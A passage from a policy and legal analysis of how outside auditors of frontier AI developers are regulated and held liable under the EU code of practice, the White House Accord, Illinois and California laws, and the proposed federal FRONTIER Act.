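The attestation standards also allow a CPA to give an opinion only where there are suitable criteria, which must be objective and complete enough for different accountants to reach similar conclusions. Journal of Accountancy reports that AI has no comprehensive framework yet. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the audit software company Caseware, describes a "scope negotiation" in which the developer works out which risks it wants to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. A developer that never mentions biological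 weapons could therefore get a clean opinion on the other risks.

Caseware calls its document an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in some places. Other firms can do the same. An evaluation report may contain the same tests as an assurance report, but it is harder for a regulator or a court to hold its signer to the standards of a profession the signer never claimed to belong to.

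### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models imposes its requirements on developers. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for risks such as biological attacks or loss of control. The evaluators must have significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

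In return, the developer has to give the evaluators enough access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers without permission, which helps to keep the tests secret. For models already on the market, developers also promise not to retaliate legally against outside researchers who test in good faith and meet certain conditions. This addresses part of the problem the German court identified in the PIP litigation, that a strict certifier had to worry about claims from the manufacturer.

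A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The second exception could matter because so few organisations can test for biological risks.

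The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act's rules on these models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot fine a careless evaluator. The code does not require evaluators to carry insurance, as notified bodies must, and no authority licenses them or inspects their work. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign when it came out in July 2025.

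### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has asked for outside auditors but has made no rules for the auditors or the companies they audit. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

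*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies that train and deploy the most capable models should have internal controls to monitor for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and hacking by the models. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

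President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Duball notes that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Illinois and California have passed laws on AI auditors, but the accord imposes no legal duty on anyone.

The administration's AI task force set deadlines on December 3, after meeting with the companies. Each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried in The Jerusalem Post. The companies must also announce by then how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review their compliance.

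A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check, and the board committee may meet before the auditor has examined anything. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A developer could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then delay the audit indefinitely.

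The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is a familiar task for an accounting firm. Under the December announcement, the auditor monitors "model safety", which sounds more like METR's work and might require access to unreleased models. A company could hire an accounting firm that knows little about testing for biological weapons, or a research group that has never audited a company's controls, and claim in either case to have done what it promised.

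### Auditors who want rules for auditors

Two firms that sell such audits have complained about the gaps. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work.

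In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another compliance auditor, also calls for rules for the profession. He argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. BF Borgers is a good example of such undercutting, since it kept gaining clients despite its bad inspection reports.

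Both firms would gain from the rules they recommend, because requirements for qualifications and accreditation would favour companies that already have them. Such rules might also keep out a small research group that understands the models better. The firms' interest is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but it doesn't make the complaint wrong. The accord has no equivalent of the EU's bans on consulting by notified bodies, and the client can set the scope, fee and deadline.

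Neither the White House nor the six companies seem to have replied. The closest they came was on the day of the signing, when, in remarks Duball quotes, Trump doubted that outsiders could easily examine such complex models and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Trump's doubt has some merit, as METR's six days at OpenAI suggest. It is also a reason to give auditors more time and access, and to check who they are.

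Even a good auditor's findings may go no further than the client's board. As Mascellino describes it, the accord provides for reports to the board committee but not for publication, so outsiders may learn only that the company hired an auditor. A hospital that never sees a report cannot easily claim to have relied on it. Directors may be more exposed, because shareholders of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American ones are, can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. A written warning from an outside auditor would be good evidence in such a suit.

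Investors would have a stronger claim against an evaluator whose conclusions appeared in a prospectus. Anthropic has filed a prospectus for its initial public offering. If it or another developer quoted an evaluator's certificate in a registration statement, and the evaluator agreed to be named as an expert, the evaluator would have to prove under section 11 that it had investigated properly. The rating agencies refused such consent in 2010, and an AI evaluator with few assets would have even more reason to refuse.

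None of the six companies appears to have named its auditor by early December. Schellman is an obvious candidate for Anthropic because it has already certified the company's management of AI. The accord would not require either company to disclose that earlier work to the public, or to explain why it did or did not affect Schellman's independence.

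## The Illinois and California laws on AI auditors

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire auditors, but it has almost no means of punishing a bad auditor. California's rules for AI auditors do not require any developer to hire one. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, followed in September.

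An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also started with an audit clause. Legislators dropped both clauses, and the laws that passed rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

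### What an Illinois auditor certifies

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some companies to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control.

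The developer decides what the plan contains, including how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. Suppose a developer sets that threshold at 45 out of 50 weapons tasks. Its next model completes 40, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards. An auditor who thinks the threshold is reckless can still truthfully report that the developer followed its plan.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

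Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest" or mention consulting, so it is unclear whether a firm that had helped write a developer's plan could later audit it. The developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. But nobody has to approve the auditor in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether a candidate qualifies. Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing that has no settled meaning yet for frontier AI.

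### Evidence the auditor may not keep

An Illinois auditor has a legal right to see whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. METR, by contrast, depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access. But the developer may forbid an Illinois auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove anything from the building.

These precautions are understandable, because a leak could help someone steal or misuse the model, but they could also leave the auditor without the working papers that auditors of listed companies must keep. The Illinois act requires the developer to keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but it does not require anyone to keep the evidence behind the report. Without that evidence, a plaintiff would have trouble proving that an audit was done badly, and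 a careful auditor could have just as much trouble defending the work.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, where it can.

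The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may withhold the same passages even if they ask to see the report. They might get the full text in an investigation or a lawsuit, but they would first need a reason to suspect something. METR negotiated a statement that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Illinois does not require a similar statement from its auditors, though the requirement would be easy to add.

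### What happens to a careless auditor in Illinois

Suppose a developer skipped some of the safety tests in its plan, and the auditor signed a favourable report without checking. Illinois does not license auditors of AI developers, so it would have no such licence to revoke, although an accountant might lose a CPA licence. Nobody inspects the auditor's work. From 2027 the state will publish a list of large developers, which must disclose their main owners and pay for administering the act, but it will not keep a list of auditors. The act's whistleblower protections cover a developer's staff but not the auditor's.

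The fines fall on developers too. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them. Failing to have the required audit is a violation. The attorney general could argue that a worthless audit does not meet the requirement, and a developer fined on that ground might sue its auditor for breach of contract.

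That is an indirect way to punish an auditor, and the fines are small for companies of this size. If a thorough audit cost $2 million and a superficial one $500,000, a developer would save $1.5 million by choosing the superficial one. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum first fine, it would be $500,000 better off.

People harmed by a bad audit can still try to sue under ordinary negligence law. The Illinois act creates no private right of action, so nobody can sue a developer or an auditor merely for breaking it. But the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and it gives auditors no immunity. Injured people's lawyers might also cite the act's requirement to follow accepted auditing standards as evidence of how careful the auditor should have been, though no court has yet considered this.

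Existing law offers little to people who have only lost money. An Illinois statute protects accountants from an outsider's negligence claims unless the accountant knew that a main purpose of the work was to benefit or influence that outsider. Auditors who are not accountants do not have this protection, but Illinois courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. They make an exception for businesses that supply information to guide other people's transactions. A hospital that bought a model after reading the audit report on the developer's website could try to use that exception. The auditor would reply that the report was about compliance with a state law and was never meant to guide purchases.

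Someone who was physically hurt would have a better chance. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court, applying Florida law, held an insurer liable to workers hurt when a construction hoist fell, because the insurer had inspected the site carelessly. But a person injured by an AI model would have to show that a careful audit would have prevented the injury. The Illinois auditor reports once a year and cannot stop a release, so the developer could argue that the model would have been on the market anyway.

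### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 was originally about occupational therapists' patient records, but by March 2025 state senator Jerry McNerney had rewritten it to let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence to a lawsuit unless the harm was intentional.

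The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, called this "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems with certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for problems, since harm from a problem they did not know about could not be intentional.

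As the *Bily* court reasoned, a defendant gains from being careful only if care lowers the chance that a court will hold it liable. Under the proposed defence, that chance would fall to zero once the model was certified, so further care would not reduce the developer's damages.

The case for the shield was that developers would take precautions to earn a certificate, which required "heightened care", instead of taking them for fear of a lawsuit. Academics who supported the bill also thought independent experts could update safety standards faster than a legislature. This might have worked with strict certifiers, but the bill gave them little reason to be strict. Committee staff expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and the worst penalty for a lax certifier was losing its approval. The attorney general had to approve at least one certifier and could not change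 the certifier's plan. Each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and believed only a handful of organisations would qualify.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that good certificates did not need special protection. It said a developer could already tell a court that it had met a respected standard, and an injured person should be able to argue that the standard was poor. Its members have an interest in keeping lawsuits possible, but this is a good argument.

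McNerney then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The injured person could overcome this presumption with evidence that the court found contradicted it. This protection was much weaker than immunity, because expert testimony that the developer had skipped an obvious test might have been enough to overcome it. It also covered only developers, while the original defence had also covered companies that used the model.

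By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. *SB 813* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) describes a version that set up a state commission and independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies approved by the government to assess AI developers. Legislators later removed the commission too and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department.

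One trace of the shield remains in the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A jury may therefore hear about the audit and decide that it was worthless, which is roughly what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do.

### Designation without an obligation

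SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how organisations will apply for IVO status and how it will suspend or remove them. The law does not set a date for the first approval.

Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider the applicants' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates if the fee does not depend on the result.

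In writing its removal procedures, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity and any other conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. This list would cover most of what went wrong at BF Borgers, the audit firm that invented its working papers. But the law does not expressly allow the agency to inspect an IVO's files. Each IVO sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report need not include the results of any assessment.

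The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the system as voluntary. No developer has to hire an IVO, and an evaluator can test models without the IVO designation. The designation therefore works more like accreditation than a licence, and losing it will hurt an evaluator only if customers, insurers or courts come to care about it.

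### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 comes closer to licensing. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and provides contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and an account of its standard procedures. It does not have to pass an exam or show any minimum experience. The register must carry a prominent statement that California does not endorse the auditors listed.

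A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer had followed its SB 53 safety plan would presumably count. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon probably would not, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls. The evaluator whose weapons test is secret may therefore never have to register.

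California's conduct rules are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors may not review their own work or have any relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had an important role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. The audit team must have the skills to do the audit competently. Each report must disclose any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, and the auditor must keep supporting documents for ten years. The ten-year rule would be very hard to follow if a developer insisted on the Illinois restrictions on copying.

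The auditor also signs a statement that the audit met the law's requirements. If the statement is false, a plaintiff could challenge it in court, as investors challenged BDO's similar statement about its own work.

Some of the rules became weaker before the law was final. As first introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025) barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start work for the developer the day after it ends. The first version also expressly banned deliberate false statements in audit reports. The final law omits that ban, although such a statement would still breach the duty to report impartially and might be fraud.

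Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not silence or punish employees who do. The agency may investigate and demand the information it reasonably needs. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general. It can also remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 does not set any fines.

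Accountants who follow their profession's own standards automatically satisfy the independence and reporting rules. The agency refers violations by accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which can take away their licences. A careless AI audit could therefore end an accountant's career, while a research group, which may understand the models much better, risks only its place on the register.

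The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. They wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, and said that AI auditing hardly existed as a profession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection inferred that the lack of rules for auditors was the main obstacle to requiring audits. That may be too generous to the associations, whose members would have to pay for the audits, but their point about accountability is sound, and the final law addresses only part of it.

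### Two complaints in New York City

California's system depends on complaints, and New York City's experience with complaint-based enforcement is discouraging. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using software that largely decides whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor needs no licence. The fines, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, apply to employers and employment agencies.

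The audit is much simpler than a test for dangerous capabilities. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and race, then divides each rate by the highest one. If it selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/40, or 0.6. The employer must publish these ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so no result counts as a failure.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

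In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

These figures mostly concern employers who skipped the audit or did not publish it properly. Complaints would be even less likely to expose careless auditors, because a job applicant can notice that a company's website has no audit report but cannot tell whether the ratios in a published one are correct.

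Under AB 1405, the auditor only has to give its report to the client, so outsiders might never see it. The client is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient, and competitors will rarely know what happened. That leaves mainly the auditor's own staff, so the protection for whistleblowers is probably the most useful part of the complaint system.

### The three laws compared

The table shows what each law would do about a careless auditor.

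| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | None | Compulsory registration from 2029, with no test of competence | Optional IVO status, with procedures due by 2028 |
| Inspection | None | Investigation after a complaint | No express power to inspect files |
| Penalty for the auditor | None; fines fall on developers | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of IVO status |
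| Private suit | No new right to sue; existing claims survive | No new right to sue and no immunity | No liability just for missing a standard, and no immunity |

California's rules are better for this purpose, but they do not apply to the audits Illinois requires. A firm that California had removed from its register for careless work could still audit a developer for Illinois if the developer said the firm was competent.

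Even in California, the threat to careless auditors depends on how often anyone checks their work. Re-examining finished audits at random would probably expose far more careless work than complaints will. The agency might be able to introduce such checks without a new law, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further regulations and requires auditors to keep the necessary documents. Its current power to demand information, however, can be used only after a complaint.

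Federal rules may displace the Illinois audit rule. Illinois already allows developers to follow an equivalent federal audit rule instead of its own, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override state audit rules altogether.

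## The FRONTIER Act, which pairs a licence with immunity from suit

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want the federal government to license some of the organisations that assess AI developers. Their bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would also protect those organisations from almost any lawsuit if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe much as Illinois does, as a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

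A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, issue the licences and take them away.

### Two kinds of attestor

Section 4 of the bill covers large developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside party every year to check that they followed it. The audit is nearly the same as the one in Illinois, and the developer may likewise forbid the auditor to take notes. But the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the plans, so a developer would have less freedom to write one that is easy to comply with. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence.

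Section 5 would also require very large developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. If a developer decides that a model is dangerous only when it completes 45 of 50 weapons tasks, the section 4 auditor checks whether the developer kept to that figure, and the IVO has to decide whether the figure is reckless.

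The standard for that decision is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In its simplest form, a model passes if

B > p × H

Here B is the expected benefit, p the chance of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were 10%, the expected harm would be $100 billion and the model would fail. Probably nobody can yet estimate p to within a factor of ten, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

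King, in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, praises the bill for licensing organisations instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because best practices will change. This is sensible, since a test for dangerous capabilities can be out of date within months. But it also means that anyone who accuses an IVO of carelessness will have few written standards to cite, a problem that people who sue rating agencies also face.

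### What an IVO would have to do

An organisation would apply for a licence by submitting a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, and how it will prescribe fixes and check that developers make them. The plan would also name any subcontractors and give the staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could take advice from expert panels.

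The applicant would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the details to regulations, which will be hard to write because the developer picks the IVO and the bill provides no source of money other than the developer. Section 4 bans fees that depend on the result of the audit, but Section 5 does not, so the regulations would have to add that ban.

Once hired, an IVO would have much better access than METR had at OpenAI. The developer must promptly hand over unredacted records on request and let the IVO speak to its staff. Security restrictions must be reasonable and narrow, and the IVO must describe any important limits in its report. Both sides must keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that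 oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The five-year rule preserves the evidence the IVO relied on, but the bill does not specify what a developer must record while building a model.

At least every six months, the IVO must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the wording first. The lead assessor signs a certification that the report is accurate and omits nothing important, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the IVO has seven more days to sign an opinion on whether that response is adequate.

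If an IVO determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it determines that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, and a developer that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. But both deadlines run from the IVO's own determination, so neither duty arises if the IVO doesn't investigate. TÜV Rheinland might have had a better defence in the PIP case if it had never opened the purchasing records, and an IVO would have a similar reason to limit its investigation.

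The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of each report. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the full report and the supporting materials, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that other officials thought too broad. (The bill is less clear about section 4 audits. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, while another tells developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.)

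The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This power is the closest any American law or bill on AI auditors has come so far to Gujarat's rechecks, and it would work for secret tests. However, the Under Secretary would not have to use it, and an IVO that expected rechecks only after an incident would have little to fear in an ordinary year.

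### A licence that depends on the result

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of several findings, including a misleading plan, a loss of independence, methods that technology has made obsolete, and failure to carry out the IVO's duties. The most unusual ground is that models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can then keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the defect and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't make it.

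This last ground applies even if the IVO was not careless and nobody has been hurt. An IVO that ran every sensible test and missed a danger nobody had thought of would still lose its licence. A recheck showing that the safeguards were inadequate all along is enough to revoke it. The PCAOB, by contrast, does not revoke an audit firm's registration merely because a listed client's accounts were wrong.

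An IVO can most obviously protect itself by listing every conceivable defect. American rating agencies may have done something similar after 2010, when their ratings became lower and less informative to investors. The follow-up opinion limits this tactic, because an IVO that lists many defects must soon sign a judgment on whether the developer's fixes are adequate. Approving the fixes leaves the IVO exposed again, but the developer will look for another IVO if it never approves anything.

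There are two reasons to doubt that officials would revoke many licences. First, the standard would let an IVO argue after a disaster that the chance of it happening had been only 1% and that the model's benefits had still outweighed its risks. Second, there may be very few IVOs. The duty to hire one begins only a year after the first licence goes to an IVO with capacity to take on clients, so if nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. If two qualify and one loses its licence, all its clients must turn to the other, much as a Big Four firm's clients would have to turn to the remaining three. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs and on threats to their independence.

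The bill does not let the Under Secretary fine an IVO. The regulations could require corrective action for lesser failures, but for serious ones the Under Secretary can only revoke the licence or do nothing. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million in future profit and skipping a round of tests saves $200,000. Skipping the tests is profitable if it raises the IVO's chance of losing the licence by less than two percentage points, so the threat of revocation deters an IVO only if the Under Secretary checks its work.

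### No civil penalty for a false report

Section 5 forbids an IVO from knowingly making an important false statement or omission in a report or opinion. The section's civil penalties, up to $1 million for each day of a violation, apply only to very large developers. An IVO that lies in an assessment therefore cannot face them, although a very large developer that lies in its response to the assessment can. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes the penalty as one for developer violations.

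This may be an oversight, because the drafting is uneven. The list of violations that carry a penalty includes the clause under which state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, which a developer can hardly violate, but omits the next clause, on keeping records. An IVO or developer that destroyed the evidence behind a report would therefore face no civil penalty under the section.

The Attorney General might be able to ask a court to order an IVO to comply, although that power appears under the heading "Developer violations". An IVO that lied in a report would also risk prosecution, because every report goes to a government official. A general federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully, but not carelessly, make an important false statement to the government.

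### What the immunity covers

Under section 5(q), people who suffer losses from a catastrophe cannot sue an IVO under state or federal law if it had assessed the model and held a licence at the time. The one exception is a claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's regulations and guidance cannot be found to have committed willful misconduct.

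The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs for public health emergencies. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Recklessness, which was enough for the fraud claim against BDO, does not meet this definition. Even a deliberate lie might not meet it, because an IVO that hides a defect with a 1% chance of causing disaster can argue that harm was never highly likely.

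Victims would also struggle to get evidence. They could not demand documents from the IVO until the court had ruled on any request by the IVO to dismiss the case, or the time for making one had passed. The material that officials hold would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The investors in the BDO case, by contrast, could learn what had gone wrong from a newspaper and a regulator.

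Some of the immunity's boundaries are odd. An incident that injures 40 people and does little damage is not a catastrophe under the bill. On a natural reading, the immunity therefore does not apply and the victims could sue the IVO for ordinary negligence, which they could not do if the same mistake injured 60 people.

The immunity also does not clearly extend to subcontractors. An IVO may pay a specialist group to run a secret biological weapons test, and the group must meet all the IVO's obligations for that work. Under the bill, the group also "shall stand in the place of the retaining IVO", but a court might not read that phrase as including the immunity. In that case the subcontractor, which has the fewest assets, could be the only evaluator the victims could sue.

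The bill gives no immunity to Section 4 auditors, who check compliance, but protects the organisations that judge whether a model is dangerous. Ordinary state law would govern claims against the auditors, so a lender or investor would usually have a weak case and an injured person a better one. A firm with an IVO licence might be able to do both jobs for one developer and claim immunity for both, because the immunity depends on who the defendant is and which model it assessed.

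### A careless assessment

In this invented example, an IVO called Calder assesses a model from a developer called Northgate. Northgate has recently opened the model to outside programmers through a separate channel. Calder's assessor should test the safety filters on that channel but accepts Northgate's word that they match the filters on its chatbot. They don't match, but Calder signs a favourable report in March. In June an attacker uses the channel to get help making a nerve agent, which kills 60 people and costs nearby businesses $400 million.

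The table shows what each party could do to Calder, and how that would change if the assessor had known about the missing filters and lied.

| Who | If Calder was careless | If Calder lied |
|---|---|---|
| Families of the dead | Nothing | Sue in federal court for willful misconduct, with a fair chance of losing |
| Businesses that lost money | Nothing | Nothing |
| Northgate | Probably nothing, because its losses come from the attack | Probably nothing |
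| The Under Secretary | Demand the working papers, order a new assessment and revoke the licence | The same |
| The US Attorney General | No civil penalty | No civil penalty, but possible prosecution for false statements |
| State attorneys general | No civil penalty | No civil penalty |

The Under Secretary would have to revoke Calder's licence if the safeguards were found inadequate, because Calder had not flagged the missing filters. Revocation could end Calder's business, but it would not compensate anyone.

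The families and businesses could still sue Northgate under ordinary state law, because the immunity protects only the IVO. Northgate would probably tell the jury that a federally licensed expert had approved its safeguards. The plaintiffs would then be arguing about the quality of Calder's work, even though Calder could not be held liable. They could also sue Northgate's section 4 auditor if it had carelessly reported that the company followed its plan, though they would have to show that a careful audit would have prevented the attack.

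### For and against the immunity

The sponsors' summary does not mention the immunity. The first argument for it is that new firms may not become IVOs if one mistake can bankrupt them. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. If a court valued each of the 60 deaths at $10 million, Calder would owe $600 million, perhaps many times its assets. Justice Lucas similarly warned in *Bily* that liability out of proportion to an auditor's fault would make audits scarcer. When Congress exposed rating agencies to more liability in 2010, they refused to let issuers quote their ratings in prospectuses, and the SEC let issuers of asset-backed securities leave the ratings out.

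Immunity may also weaken deterrence less than it seems to. If Calder has $20 million in assets and insurance, a court can take no more than that, however many people die. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its mistake leads to a disaster and a successful suit, its expected loss is $20,000, far less than the $200,000 it saves by skipping tests. A licence that officials might really revoke would give it more reason to be careful.

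Eckstein and Shapira, however, argued that public enforcers should give companies credit for using outside experts only if the experts face a meaningful threat of liability or, at minimum, transparency. The bill offers some transparency because officials can read everything. Whether that is enough depends on how often they do, and the families in the example cannot make them read anything.

A more specific objection comes from the PIP litigation, in which Germany's highest civil court wanted patients to be able to sue because a certifier otherwise risked a claim only for being too strict, from the manufacturer. The FRONTIER Act would recreate that imbalance by giving an IVO more protection from lawsuits when it approves a dangerous model than when it stops a safe one. If Calder wrongly warned of imminent danger and the government suspended Northgate's model, the immunity would not cover Northgate's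 claim for lost sales, because no catastrophe would have occurred. The bill doesn't limit such a claim, though Northgate's contract might.

The need for enough IVOs is a good reason to limit their liability. Congress could set a limit, as it did in Section 11 of the Securities Act, which limits an auditor's liability to the size of the offering. The need for IVOs is a much weaker reason to abolish liability for carelessness, and it doesn't justify stopping businesses from suing over a deliberate lie, since honest IVOs gain nothing from that protection.

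### From the June draft to the end of this Congress

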